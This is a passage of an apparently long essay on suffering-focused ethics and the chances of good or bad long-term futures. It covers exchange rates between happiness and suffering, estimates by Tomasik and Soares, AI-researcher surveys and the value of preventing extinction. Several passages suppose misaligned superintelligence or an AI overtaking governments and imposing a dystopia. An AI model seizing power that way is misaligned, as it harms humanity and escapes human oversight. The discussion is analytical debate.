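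The zero point between pleasure and pain is hard to find. On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik discusses a simple reinforcement-learning program with a fixed lifespan. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the program's best behavior. Rewards of −5 and −1 lead to the same choices as rewards of 5 and 9, so an observer can't tell from those choices whether the program is in pain. Tomasik suspects that animals differ because their brains have separate systems for reward and punishment, which may save energy by letting both stay fairly inactive in ordinary moments. But he remains "very confused" about why animals have both pleasure and pain.

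A person may make the same choices whether she puts her concern about suffering into the size of the bad future, B, or into the exchange rate, k. Suppose she would accept a day of agony only in return for at least twenty days of bliss. She could say that a day of agony contains twenty times as many units as a day of bliss, and set k at 1. Or she could say that both contain the same number of units, and set k at 20. The product k × B is the same either way, and so are her choices. The difference matters for Shulman's argument. The prospect of much stronger pleasures should change her mind if she only thinks that agony is a stronger experience than any pleasure she knows, but not if she thinks suffering matters more than happiness of the same strength.

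### Whether evolution explains away concern about suffering

Some people use Shulman's evolutionary point against suffering-focused ethics in general. They say we give suffering priority only because evolution made our pains stronger than our pleasures, and that we would stop doing so if we had experienced the extremes of both. The writer Magnus Vinding responds in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*.

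Vinding accepts that avoiding the worst events probably mattered more to our ancestors' reproduction than achieving the best ones. But he denies that his view rests on comparing strong pains with weak pleasures. DiGiovanni says his intuition stays the same even when the happiness is clearly more intense than the suffering. Vinding also cites Roger Thisdell, a meditator who has experienced many kinds of unusually intense bliss and still denies that pleasure exists as something positive. These reports show that the evolutionary explanation doesn't fit everyone who gives priority to suffering, but they are weak evidence about the value of pleasure, since other people might feel the same bliss and conclude the opposite.

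Lack of experience can also make people misjudge both extremes, since most have felt neither the greatest possible pleasure nor the worst possible suffering. According to some followers of the ancient philosopher Epicurus, the best a mind can feel is the complete absence of disturbance. If they are right, many people have come fairly close to the best possible state but remain very far from the worst.

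Evolution could also have biased us in favour of happiness. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues that humans have an "existence bias" and will do almost anything to stay alive. Vinding suggests that this makes people too ready to believe that the good in life can outweigh the bad. Each side can therefore accuse the other of an evolved bias, but neither accusation shows how much suffering matters.

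Vinding argues that intense suffering seems to have helped animals compete. If future minds also have to compete, they may keep the same mixture of strong pains and weaker pleasures. H = D could still be true, since nobody would design hedonium or dolorium to compete, but this possibility makes the claim less reassuring. If competition prevents people from spending energy on hedonium, most feelings will belong to minds that do other work, which Shulman's argument does not cover.

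### Choosing an exchange rate

In suffering-focused views, k is greater than 1, the classical utilitarian value. It is finite in weak versions, but strong versions have no finite k, at least for the worst suffering.

In *On purported positive goods “outweighing” suffering*, Vinding (2020) tests the classical view with a scene in the Colosseum, where torturers inflict agony on one person to entertain a crowd. If the victim suffers a million units and each spectator enjoys one, a show with 1,000,001 spectators produces more happiness than suffering. Utilitarians often reply that nobody should do this in practice or that the case is unrealistic. Vinding answers that the torture would still be justified in principle under their theory.

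In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) suggests a better defence when he discusses Le Guin's city of Omelas. He thinks readers recoil because the citizens use an innocent child as a means to their own happiness, which is wrong whatever the totals of joy and suffering. He then imagines that the child lives in a faraway country and the city's joy doesn't depend on her misery, but rescuing her would destroy the city. In this case, he no longer feels that the joy of Omelas is too little to justify letting her suffer. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld says he keeps his own intuition after a similar change, so the test doesn't settle the matter, but it shows that someone can condemn the Colosseum without giving suffering extra weight.

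Even on weak suffering-focused views, the Colosseum show can be a net good. At k = 100, it becomes one once there are more than 100 million spectators. Defenders of these views also have to explain why k should be 100 instead of 10 or 1,000. Knutsson adds that giving pain more weight than an equal quantity of pleasure makes sense only if the two come in comparable quantities, so his doubts about Shulman's units apply here too.

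Even one person may not have a single exchange rate between happiness and suffering. Althaus imagines a woman called Anna who would want many years of a flourishing life in return for one minute of torture, but would accept a week of depression for one hour of flourishing. To find out how much people's rates vary, he proposes asking them for the smallest X at which they would create a new world containing a utopia of X people and 100 people in extreme suffering. An answer of one million would mean 10,000 happy people for each person suffering. Althaus expects that some answers will be arbitrary numbers, but thinks this is often still better than making the whole decision arbitrarily.

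Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2024) ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants for *Population ethical intuitions*, partly to learn whether people weigh happiness and suffering equally. A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, a discussion of the study, noted that participants gave suffering more weight. This favours an exchange rate above 1 if philosophers should defer to public opinion. The commenter doubted that they should, because participants also thought that adding unhappy people could be good if it raised average happiness, which can happen only when the existing people are even unhappier.

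### Suffering that nothing outweighs

In 1973, a propane explosion killed Dax Cowart's father and severely burned two thirds of Cowart's skin. He repeatedly asked to die, but doctors treated him by force for ten months. He later earned a law degree, married and led what he considered a happy life. He still wished the doctors had let him die, and thought no happiness could compensate for what he had gone through.

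Vinding argues in *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering* that no happiness could justify creating, or failing to prevent, suffering as bad as this. He thinks we should give total priority to preventing suffering that the sufferer, at that moment, considers impossible to outweigh. Cowart is an unusually good witness because he stood by his judgement long after the pain had ended. But in his case, the same person had both the suffering and the happiness. Vinding's principle also covers cases where the happiness goes to somebody else, and there it is even harder to defend the claim that the happiness makes up for the suffering.

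The question becomes more pressing for a civilisation that fills galaxies. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* describes the "Astronomical Atrocity Problem", Vinding's name for the question of whether any amount of good can outweigh the extreme and incessant suffering of trillions of beings, even if they are a tiny minority. In the earlier example of a civilisation around one star, one mind in a billion suffered severely, which amounted to 3.8 trillion victims.

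A person in ecstasy might say just as sincerely that her pleasure was worth any amount of pain. Vinding doubts that such a state exists, but grants that her judgement and the torture victim's could not both be right. He chooses to side with whoever is worst off. Many people share his sympathy for the victim, but sympathy alone doesn't show that the victim is right.

Vinding also accepts the uncomfortable consequence that a split second of suffering the victim considers impossible to outweigh is worse than any length of intense suffering just below that threshold. He thinks this matters little in practice, because anyone who suffered intensely for long enough would almost certainly reach the threshold.

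Mogensen shows that people can arrive at a similar view from premises that look quite moderate:

1. Ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
2. It follows that one tortured life is also worse than any number of these mildly bad lives. If a thousand mildly bad lives were at least as bad as one tortured life, ten trillion of them would be at least as bad as ten billion tortured lives, which contradicts step 1.
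3. However many wonderful lives we add to a population, adding enough mildly bad lives alongside them makes the outcome worse.
4. Since one tortured life is worse than all those mildly bad lives, adding it alongside the wonderful lives makes the outcome worse too.

So no number of wonderful lives can make up for one tortured life. The argument assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the rankings are transitive (if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C), and that people unaffected by a choice don't affect the ranking. Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion, but he finds that giving up these assumptions does little to avoid it.

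Classical utilitarians reject step 1 because they think enough small harms add up to any large one. They must therefore accept that some vast number of slightly bad lives would be worse than ten billion lives of unbroken agony. Others may instead reject step 3 and hold that the best lives contain something so important, such as autonomy or meaning, that no number of mildly bad lives can outweigh it. This lets them keep step 1 without concluding that a single tortured life would spoil a utopia.

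### The empty world

If reducing suffering is all that matters, no outcome is better than an empty universe, and anyone who could end all sentient life at once ought to do so. Mogensen reports that many philosophers treat this as a decisive objection to the view. The view he derives from his four steps seems to rank extinction just as highly, since somebody will almost certainly live a tortured life at some point.

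Knutsson accepts the ranking and writes, "A population size of zero is the best possible population size." *Against negative utilitarianism* rejects the view that only avoiding pain matters as trivially false, arguing that preventing a pinprick is less valuable than creating an unimaginably large amount of happiness.

Other people with strong suffering-focused views say they need not welcome the end of the world. According to Vinding, destroying a paradise would cause other harms, such as premature deaths, frustrated wishes and violations of rights, and preventing these could matter more than preventing someone's mild pain. Most of these harms don't arise if nobody exists yet. He could therefore refuse both to destroy a happy world and to create one at the cost of a single victim. Mogensen points out that what we should do doesn't follow from a ranking of outcomes alone, and that we may have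 separate reasons to preserve humanity. The threshold for a tortured life could also be so high that nobody will ever live one.

Vinding adds that classical utilitarians face a version of the same problem. If a world's happiness and suffering balanced exactly, one more pinprick would make the total negative, and they would have to prefer that the world end. This is true, but such a balance would be an extraordinary coincidence, whereas someone who counts only suffering must prefer an empty universe to any world in which anyone suffers.

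### Tomasik's own numbers

Tomasik once showed how far the exchange rate could change his own verdict on the future. In the comments on *Four focus areas of effective altruism*, another participant reported that even Tomasik expected happiness to exceed suffering by a factor of between 2 and 50, if one trades pleasure against pain at ordinary rates. Tomasik replied that these bounds seemed reasonable but that he considered ordinary people's rates "insane". He described them as something like accepting one minute of medieval torture for a few days or weeks of good life. At his own rate, he wrote, the future was "almost guaranteed to be negative in expectation". (He still gave a roughly 30% chance that colonising space would be for the better, because it might prevent suffering elsewhere.)

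To get a negative result across the whole range, a person must give suffering more than 50 times its ordinary weight. This is less extreme than it sounds. Someone who wanted a year of good life, rather than a week, to make up for a minute of torture would be giving suffering about 52 times as much weight. Many people who try to imagine that minute may think a year is a modest amount to ask for.

Another participant said that by "insane" Tomasik meant only that the rates were very different from his own, and that Tomasik admitted there was no reason to favour his rate over other people's. The participants also disagreed about what ordinary rates are. One suspected that people come closer to Tomasik's rate when they are clearly thinking about others rather than themselves. Someone replied that people don't put down a pet with a painful but treatable injury, and that they approve of having children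 whose lives will contain some pain. But in these examples the pain is usually bearable and the one who feels it also gets the benefit, so they are weak evidence of what people would accept on behalf of a torture victim who gets nothing in return.

The range from 2 to 50 is wide enough to change the conclusion even for someone with moderate views. A person who gives suffering ten times its ordinary weight would consider the future well worth having if the true factor were 50, and much worse than nothing if it were 2.

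## Estimates of how likely each kind of future is

Few people have published a probability for a good or a bad long-term future. Those who have were mostly guessing, because nobody has observed any civilisation like ours reach its distant future, so there is no frequency to base an estimate on. They were also answering different questions. One man gave a single ambiguous statement a probability of 1% on one reading and 99% on another.

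### One statement, two readings

Tomasik asked people how likely it was that space colonisation along broadly human lines "will cause net suffering if it happens". Pablo Stafforini, a classical utilitarian, took this to mean that there would be more suffering than happiness, and gave it a 1% chance. But Tomasik had meant that colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevented, regardless of any happiness it created.

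Stafforini also considered whether there would be more suffering than before colonisation. He called that virtually certain and gave it 99%. Tomasik gives about 70% to his own version, so the optimist was the more confident of the two that suffering would grow. (The two versions differ slightly, because Tomasik subtracts any suffering that colonists might prevent elsewhere.)

Tomasik later reworded the statement and answered it in Stafforini's sense as well. He put the chance at slightly below 50% that suffering would exceed happiness, as a typical classical utilitarian would measure them. He started from the idea that a random collection of minds could contain more of either. A fairly kind or fairly equal society would probably produce more happiness than suffering. But small, powerful groups have often ruled over everyone else, and most sentient beings might be as easy to ignore as animals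 are now.

The wording explains much of the gap between 1% and 70%, but a disagreement remains between 1% and nearly 50%. Stafforini has since said that his answers deserve very little weight and that he no longer endorses either figure.

Tomasik added that a few unlikely futures, either very good or very bad, may dominate the expected value, and that the very good ones are plausibly more likely. This may explain how he could think it close to a coin toss whether happiness would outweigh suffering, yet accept that happiness would be 2 to 50 times as large on average, at ordinary exchange rates between the two.

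### How Tomasik arrives at 70%

Tomasik estimated the 70% rather than calculating it. He went through the ways colonists might reduce suffering, such as rescuing animals on other planets, and found that for most of them there was an opposite effect at least as large. The remaining 30% covers several ways he might be wrong.

A main one is that aliens might settle the same stars if humans don't. Let P be the probability of that. Let Q be the probability that a rogue AI or evolutionary pressure, and not human values, ends up steering the colonists from Earth. Tomasik supposes, for the sake of argument, that colonisation under human values causes 0.5 units of suffering and that every other kind causes 1. Colonisation from Earth then causes less suffering than leaving the stars to aliens if

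Q × 1 + (1 − Q) × 0.5 < P × 1.

If Q is one half, P must be above 75%, and Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident that aliens would come. If human values were certain to prevail, P would only have to be above 50%.

The 0.5 and the 1 could also be the wrong way round. Tomasik suspects that humans are kinder than the average civilisation, but humans would tend to simulate minds like their own, which are more likely to be able to suffer.

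Tomasik is also unsure what counts as suffering. He gives perhaps a 10% chance that, after enough reflection, he would decide that ordinary physical processes in much of the universe contain a great deal of it. In that case, only an advanced civilisation might be able to reduce it. Someone who took this possibility more seriously, or thought aliens were common, could follow his reasoning and end up well below 70%.

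### Seven classes of outcome

Tomasik's statement has only two possible answers, so a future slightly worse than today gets the same answer as a universe of torture. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, writing with Rob Bensinger, sorted possible futures into seven classes, based on what happens in the part of the universe that life from Earth could reach before running into physical limits or aliens' defences. The last column of the table shows Soares's estimates for a world in which humans never build superintelligent AI and no aliens overpower them, converted to percentages from his odds of 10 : 50 : 2 : 5 : 5 : 1 : about 0.

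| Class | Meaning | Humans without superintelligence |
|---|---|---:|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the possible value | 14% |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the region with glorious human civilisations | 68% |
| Pretty good | Worse, but at least as good as filling it with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 | 3% |
| Conscious "meh" | Worse again, but no worse than an empty region, with a lot of conscious experience | 7% |
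| Unconscious "meh" | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 7% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty region, but not close to the worst possible | 1% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physics allows | under 0.5% |

Soares called his numbers rough and unstable. He knew he was unusually optimistic about human nature, since many people expect humans left to themselves to create dystopias. His optimism depends on dissatisfied groups always being free to leave and start again elsewhere. Without that freedom, he saw a big chance that humanity would fall into a bad state and stay there.

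He considered this world very unrealistic. Even if humans somehow never built superintelligence, he thought there was an 80% chance that aliens, or an AI that aliens had built, would eventually overpower them. He also considered three other scenarios:

- **Superintelligence with ideal aims.** Humans build a superintelligent AI and succeed in directing it at what they would ideally want. According to *Solving alignment isn't enough for a flourishing future*, a paper presented at a Stanford conference in 2023, Soares gives this scenario a 100% chance of a strong utopia.
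- **Misaligned superintelligence.** The same paper reports a 90% chance of a universe largely without conscious experience and a 10% chance of one that is better than nothing.
- **Aliens with superintelligence.** A randomly chosen alien species takes over the region and arranges it to suit its own values. Soares expected the result to be much better than an empty universe on average, and worse than an empty one only rarely.

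He put strong dystopia below 0.5% in all four.

### Why Soares expects so little misery

If misaligned AI leads to emptiness 90% of the time and to something better than nothing 10% of the time, any chance of a dystopia must be small enough to disappear in rounding. Soares's main reason for these estimates is that he doesn't think intelligence requires consciousness. He imagines a time machine that performs a random series of actions, checks whether the universe has filled up with paperclips, and resets time if it hasn't. The series that finally worked would look like brilliant planning to an observer, but the machine never planned or felt anything. He thinks human consciousness is largely an accident of our evolutionary history. He was 90% confident that, out of hundreds of superintelligent AI systems built at random, fewer than 1% would be conscious.

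Soares's argument is about the AI itself, whereas Tomasik, Sotala and Gloor worry about the animals it might simulate and the workers it might build. His argument leads to a near-zero chance of dystopia only if one also assumes that such an AI would have little use for minds that can feel.

Soares allows that aliens could cause more misery than a misaligned AI. A species that evolved consciousness is more likely to have aims that involve conscious experience, and would therefore produce both the best and the worst results. This resembles the worry about near misses. He guessed that aliens would still be better than a misaligned AI on average, because their values would overlap with human ones.

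### What the classes leave out

One reader complained that the first scenario was good by definition and the second bad by definition, which made Soares's estimates circular. Bensinger replied that the first estimate could at least serve as a baseline, and that misaligned AI might still lead to anything from a slight disappointment to a disaster. But the complaint does point to most of the uncertainty, which is about whether humans will succeed in giving AI ideal aims. If the only possibilities were AI with ideal aims and misaligned AI, the chance of a strong utopia would equal the chance that humans succeed. Soares's figures don't estimate that chance, so people who put it at 10% and people who put it at 90% could accept all of them.

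*Solving alignment isn't enough for a flourishing future* also describes a scenario between the two. Most work on aligning AI trains it to do what users ask, such as writing an email or fixing a program. Companies have strong reasons to want such systems, because they make money and good examples of emails are much easier to collect than good examples of a just society. A superintelligence of this kind would neither seize control nor pursue anybody's ideals. Its owners might use it to raise profits or gain influence, and animals or digital minds might suffer because nobody had asked it to help them. Soares's estimates don't cover this world, although it seems at least as likely as one in which engineers give AI ideal aims at the first attempt.

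The classes also cover ranges of value that differ greatly in size. Weak dystopia includes everything from a universe in which the bad barely outweighs the good to one that is nearly the worst possible. If the best possible future is worth 1, a 1% chance of a weak dystopia worth −0.001 reduces the expected value of the future by 0.00001. A 1% chance of one worth −0.9 reduces it by 0.009, which is 900 times as much.

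A future that is a nightmare for a minority might not count as a dystopia. Althaus and Gloor imagined a future with ten billion happy individuals for each unhappy one. If the happy lives were good enough, a classical utilitarian would put that future in the first row of the table. So the probability of an s-risk could be high even if the estimates for both kinds of dystopia are low.

Another reader started to fill in his own estimates but gave up because he could not tell whose idea of value to use. He was advised to use his own, which is reasonable for one person but makes different people's answers hard to combine. Someone who believes that no happiness can make up for torture might classify most of Soares's utopias as weak dystopias, even if they and Soares predicted the same events.

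### Anthis's list of arguments

Anthis listed arguments instead of outcomes. Six favour a good future, six favour a bad one, and eleven could go either way.

| For a good future | For a bad future |
|---|---|
| **Historical progress.** Violence, oppression, disease and poverty have declined. | **Historical harms.** Humans have a very bad record of harming one another and animals. |
| **Value through intent.** People mostly want good things, and technology gives them more control. | **Disvalue through intent.** People also want power, status and revenge. |
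| **Value through evolution.** Selection can favour altruism, especially towards later generations. | **Disvalue through evolution.** Selection tends to produce more suffering than happiness. |
| **Convergence.** Most beings who can suffer may also be able to protect themselves. | **Divergence.** Most of them may be powerless. |
| **Reasoned cooperation.** Agents gain from working together. | **Threats.** Agents can gain by threatening to cause suffering. |
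| **Discoverable moral reality.** Future beings may find moral truths and act on them. | **Treadmills.** Even people with great wealth can be very unhappy. |

In the first five rows, each argument has a near opposite, and sometimes both sides can use the same fact. Factory farming, for example, is arguably unintended, since hardly anybody wants chickens to suffer, but also arguably intended, since people could end it and choose not to. Anthis warns against counting such evidence twice and tries to divide it among the arguments it supports.

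He doubts both arguments in the last row. There may be no moral truths to discover, and even if there are, people might not care about them. If a careful proof showed that torture was good, most of us would presumably still refuse to torture anyone. The treadmill argument might also fail, because future people might learn to adjust their minds so that wealth did make them happier.

One argument that could go either way is that bad things may be simpler than good ones and so easier to produce. Anthis says he has never heard anyone claim the opposite. Another is that people in terrible circumstances often say they would rather live than die, which may show that their lives contain more value than outsiders notice, or only that they fear death. The answer can also depend on where one sets the zero point between good and bad experiences. If an AI filled the universe with minds that experienced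 only mild pleasures and mild boredom, a small change in the zero point would turn the whole future from good to bad.

Anthis gave each argument an intuitive weight, positive or negative, and the weights summed to −7. He then tried treating each extra point as a doubling, so that a weight of 1 counted as 2 and a weight of 10 as 1,024. On that scale, the average argument was −410.

The choice of scale can reverse the result. Suppose, with invented scores, that five arguments for a good future score 2 each and one argument for a bad future scores −8. Simple addition gives 10 − 8 = +2. If each point instead doubles an argument's weight, the five count as 4 each and the sixth as −256, for a total of −236. With doubling, the result also depends on how the arguments are divided. An argument with a score of 4 counts as 16, but if it is split into two arguments that score 2 each, they count as only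 8 together.

Anthis calculated the expected value of the future by combining his own estimates with other people's in several ways. The result was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. This does not mean that he gives a nightmare a 30% chance, because a 1% chance of one very bad future can make the expected value highly negative.

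In his overall view, Anthis moves his own estimate partway towards those of people who disagree with him. This is a sensible way to treat other people's evidence, but readers who then move their estimates towards his may be counting some of the same opinions twice, possibly including their own.

### Surveys of AI researchers and voters

Surveys can reach beyond the few people who write about the far future. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The worst option was "extremely bad", with extinction as its example, so the results don't distinguish researchers who feared a painless end for humanity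 from those who feared endless torture.

For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues surveyed 118 AI experts and 396 registered US voters in October 2023 about 18 risks from advanced AI, including dystopia, the collapse of civilisation and extinction. Participants rated how likely each risk was within "the next decade or two", from 0% to 100%, and separately rated how much it would affect society, from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

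The item on dystopia described an advanced AI that overtakes the world's governments and imposes a form of rule that most of humanity finds unacceptable. The examples included constant surveillance, extreme poverty, a ban on religion, and other restrictions that cause "widespread suffering or injustice". Voters and experts both considered the three existential risks much less likely than harms such as economic disruption or a loss of privacy, but much more damaging. Voters thought these risks were more likely than the experts did.

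This is closer to a question about nightmare futures, but still quite different from one. A participant could give a high probability because he expected surveillance without any suffering. The item left out human dictators, digital minds and anything more than about twenty years away, and it did not require the dystopia to last. The second slider also stopped at "catastrophic", so a participant who considered both extinction and dystopia catastrophic could not indicate that one was far worse than the other. Bostrom's unused category of "hellish severity" would have been useful here.

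Participants who rated an AI takeover as very damaging also tended to rate collapse and extinction that way, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.81. This may be because they saw all three as roughly equal disasters, or because some people are more worried in general than others.

The samples have weaknesses too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 researchers with papers at three leading machine-learning conferences, offering each a $50 gift card, and about 1.5% completed the survey. Those who replied may have been unusually worried or unusually relaxed about AI. Their average age was 32, and knowing machine learning does not make someone an expert on governments, let alone the distant future.

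### Wishful thinking and gloom

Anthis thinks that effective altruists should worry more about being too optimistic than too pessimistic. Extreme suffering is unpleasant to think about, so people tend to ignore it, play it down or explain it away. They would also rather believe that they are saving humanity than that humanity's expansion might be a tragedy. Effective altruists had also spent more than a decade trying to prevent extinction, which gave them a reason not to ask whether survival would be good. Anthis guesses that over 90% of the longtermists he discussed this with had never considered it.

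But people can also be drawn to pessimism. Anthis grants that predicting doom is fashionable in some groups, and people who are already horrified by suffering are more likely than others to spend years writing about it. Anthis co-founded the Sentience Institute, which studies how people come to care about a wider range of beings, and his conclusion favours that kind of work. Soares had long warned about misaligned AI, and his numbers make solving that problem look enormously valuable. This doesn't show that either of them is wrong, but the published estimates come from a small group of people who mostly had strong views before they chose any numbers.

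Biases can also be hard to distinguish from evidence. Anthis notes that if the worst suffering seems worse than the best happiness seems good, this could be an evolved distortion or an accurate perception. Anyone who corrects for it as a bias is assuming that it is a distortion.

Judging nightmare futures by individual stories can make them seem too likely or too unlikely. A story in which a cruel ruler takes control of AI, learns to upload minds and builds a hell may seem more believable with each added detail, although each detail makes it less likely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has only about an 11% chance. Utopian stories have many steps too, though fewer people seem to count them. People who dismiss nightmare stories one at a time can make the opposite mistake. If there are ten independent routes to a nightmare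 and each has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one happens is almost 10%.

### Numbers without a track record

Anthis defends putting numbers on such questions by citing research on superforecasters, people who have proved unusually good at predicting political and economic events. But their questions were settled soon enough for researchers to score the answers and for the forecasters to learn from their mistakes. Nobody will score an estimate about the next billion years in time for the estimator to learn from it. How well Soares predicts AI systems in the coming decades would tell us little about whether his 68% for a weak utopia was a good guess.

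Even so, the numbers can make a disagreement clearer. Without the 1% and the 99%, Tomasik and Stafforini might not have noticed that they were discussing different things. A number is also more useful if its author says how easily it would change, which Stafforini planned to do when he revised his answers. Anthis would like to see 5 to 30 people read the arguments and then give ranges instead of single figures.

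A survey like that would also have to choose its categories in advance. Someone with no idea what to expect might divide his confidence evenly among the options. With Soares's seven classes, he would give the two dystopias a total of 2/7, or about 29%. If the options were only "better than nothing" and "worse than nothing", he would give 50% to the second.

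## Whether preventing extinction is good if the future may be bad

Many people work to prevent human extinction, and the value of that work depends partly on how good or bad the future will be. If an effort lowers the probability of extinction by d, its effect on the long-term future has an expected value of

d × (F − A),

where F is the expected value of the future if humanity survives and A is the expected value of whatever happens if it doesn't. If the universe would otherwise stay empty, A is zero, and preventing extinction improves the long-term future only if F is positive. But if F is −10 and something worth −20 would take humanity's place, survival is still the better outcome.

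Extinction would also kill everyone now alive. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, written when there were 7.6 billion people, points out that this would be a vast harm even if creating new happy people has no value. Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, describes theorists who think that humanity's existence has a value of its own, beyond the welfare of future lives. Either consideration could decide the question if F and A were close. But for someone who adds up the welfare of all sentient beings, neither would count for much against a future with trillions of times as many of them as there are people today.

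### What maxipok leaves out

Bostrom's maxipok rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. The rule treats all such catastrophes as equal failures. This matters because efforts to secure a long happy future also raise the chance of a long miserable one, as Pettigrew (2022) notes in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*.

Imagine a project that lowers the probability of extinction by ten percentage points. Six of those points go to a good future worth 100, and four go to a nightmare worth −300. The probability of an OK outcome rises by six points, so maxipok recommends the project. Its expected value is

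0.06 × 100 − 0.04 × 300 = −6.

Maxipok can also give bad advice when nobody faces a nightmare. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi imagine that terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also make society permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, which would lower the value of the future by 5%. They split the effect of any action x into two parts:

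(Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb).

P is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, K is the average value of the future if humanity avoids one, and b stands for a baseline in which people waste the time or money they could have used. The first part measures the change in risk and the second the change in quality. If the future is worth 1 without a world government, the effect of creating one is

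(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04.

Maxipok considers only the first part, so it recommends the world government.

Maxipok would work well if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, but MacAskill and Assadi doubt that they are.

### The case for survival and DiGiovanni's replies

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) argue that the expected value of the future is probably positive on most views that judge outcomes by welfare, and that preventing extinction has other benefits even for people who think it is negative. DiGiovanni argues in a detailed reply that the case is much less secure.

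Brauner and Grosse-Holz began by modelling a future in which today's mix of humans and animals spreads through space. The value of that future was positive if they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, and negative if they used the square root of that number. A honeybee has about a million neurons and a person about 86 billion, so a bee counts for 1/86,000 of a person by neuron count and about 1/300 by square root. They conclude that it is unclear whether such a future would be good or bad, and they and DiGiovanni agree that today's world is a poor guide to the distant future.

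Brauner and Grosse-Holz then compare the aims of future agents with the aims we would have after long and careful thought. The two could match, be opposed or be unrelated. Opposition seems rare, since even an AI that aims only to make paperclips has no particular aversion to flourishing life. Future agents may also have more time, intelligence and knowledge for thinking about ethics. Like MacAskill's argument from good intentions, these points suggest that deliberate efforts to create happiness are more likely than deliberate efforts to create misery.

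DiGiovanni accepts that future people may be wiser than we are, but this shows only that they might make better decisions than we would, not that the future will be better than extinction. He also suspects that a civilisation which survives and spreads will tend to be biased towards existence. Its members could reflect carefully, agree with most people alive today, and still be too willing to accept extreme suffering for the sake of more life.

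**Side effects.** Agents with no interest in the welfare of their digital workers could still harm them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the happiness of minds designed for it to outweigh this harm, because a mind built to feel as much as possible may produce far more feeling per unit of energy than one built to do a job. DiGiovanni replies that many people think a good life needs a complex combination of things, such as love, knowledge and freedom, whereas physical pain is bad by itself. If those people are right, a future that falls somewhat short of the ideal might contain little of value and a lot of simple suffering. This reply would not persuade a hedonist, who would be satisfied with simple bliss.

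**Wild animals.** DiGiovanni regards the chance to help Earth's wild animals as one of the best reasons for someone who prioritizes reducing suffering to want humanity to survive. But he considers a one-in-a-million chance that people will spread wildlife, or simulations of it, on the scale of a million Earths. The expected result is one Earth's worth of extra wild-animal suffering, which would cancel the benefit even if surviving humans were certain to end all such suffering on Earth.

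**How to add up lives.** Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that each additional happy life makes the world better and that one can add welfare across lives. DiGiovanni objects that this leads to what philosophers call the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Take a world of ten billion wonderful lives, each worth 100, for a total of one trillion. A second world contains 100 billion people in torment, at −100 each, and 100 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 each. Its total is

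−10 trillion + 100 trillion = 90 trillion,

so it counts as 90 times better than the first. Giving suffering ten times the weight does not avoid the problem, because adding more barely good lives restores the result. DiGiovanni admits that the alternatives also have implications that are hard to accept, and recommends a lot of uncertainty between them.

**Other benefits of the work.** A pandemic or nuclear war is far more likely to cause a global catastrophe than to kill everyone. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that preventing such catastrophes adds about half as much long-term value as preventing extinction. Survivors of a collapse might develop worse values or race carelessly to build dangerous technology. Work against extinction also often promotes peace and international coordination. DiGiovanni agrees that these benefits are real, but thinks people who mainly want them should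 pursue them directly. He adds that a collapse might make space colonisation less likely, which a pessimist would see as a benefit of the collapse. He still considers it promising to prevent the catastrophes that would most damage global cooperation.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz find that targeted work against extinction looks "somewhat unexciting or neutral" to someone whose moral view is unusual, very stable and strongly focused on suffering. They are therefore closer to DiGiovanni on what such a person should conclude than on how many people would come to share some version of that view after more thought.

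### Leaving the decision to our descendants

If nobody today can tell whether colonising space would be good, it may seem best to let later generations decide. They could choose to stay on Earth if they found colonisation would do more harm than good, but nobody could bring humanity back after it died out. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

For this to help, later generations must understand the consequences better than we do, or have better values. They must also be willing to give up the profits of expansion and able to stop everyone else from expanding. The last condition is hard to meet. If 100 independent groups could each launch colonists, and each had a 99% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them would hold back is only about 37%.

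Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out a more basic weakness, which they illustrate with invented values for colonising space:

| Moral view we would hold after reflection | Indifferent people in control | Good people in control |
|---|---:|---:|
| Preventing suffering matters most | −100 | −10 |
| Creating happiness matters too | −5 | 100 |

If all four cases are equally likely, the average value is −3.75. If good people call off colonisation when they discover that it would be bad, the −10 becomes 0 and the average rises to −1.25. But the −100 remains, because indifferent people would go ahead anyway. Option value therefore prevents harm mainly in futures that would have gone fairly well without it. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, which assumed a 90% confidence interval of −0.9 to 0.9 for the value of the future, in arbitrary units, option value came to only 0.07.

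Tomasik is more doubtful still. He expects that if people discovered an enormous new source of computing power, most would use it to run many more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. DiGiovanni adds that a civilisation that regretted expanding would find it hard to stop the suffering that had already spread across many star systems.

Tomasik sees some value in further reflection. If suffering-focused ethics is the most convincing moral view, people who considered every argument under ideal conditions might come to accept it. But he thinks it quite plausible that somebody will take over the future regardless of what everyone else wants. So the benefit depends less on survival than on whether the survivors are tolerant and thoughtful.

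### What might replace humanity

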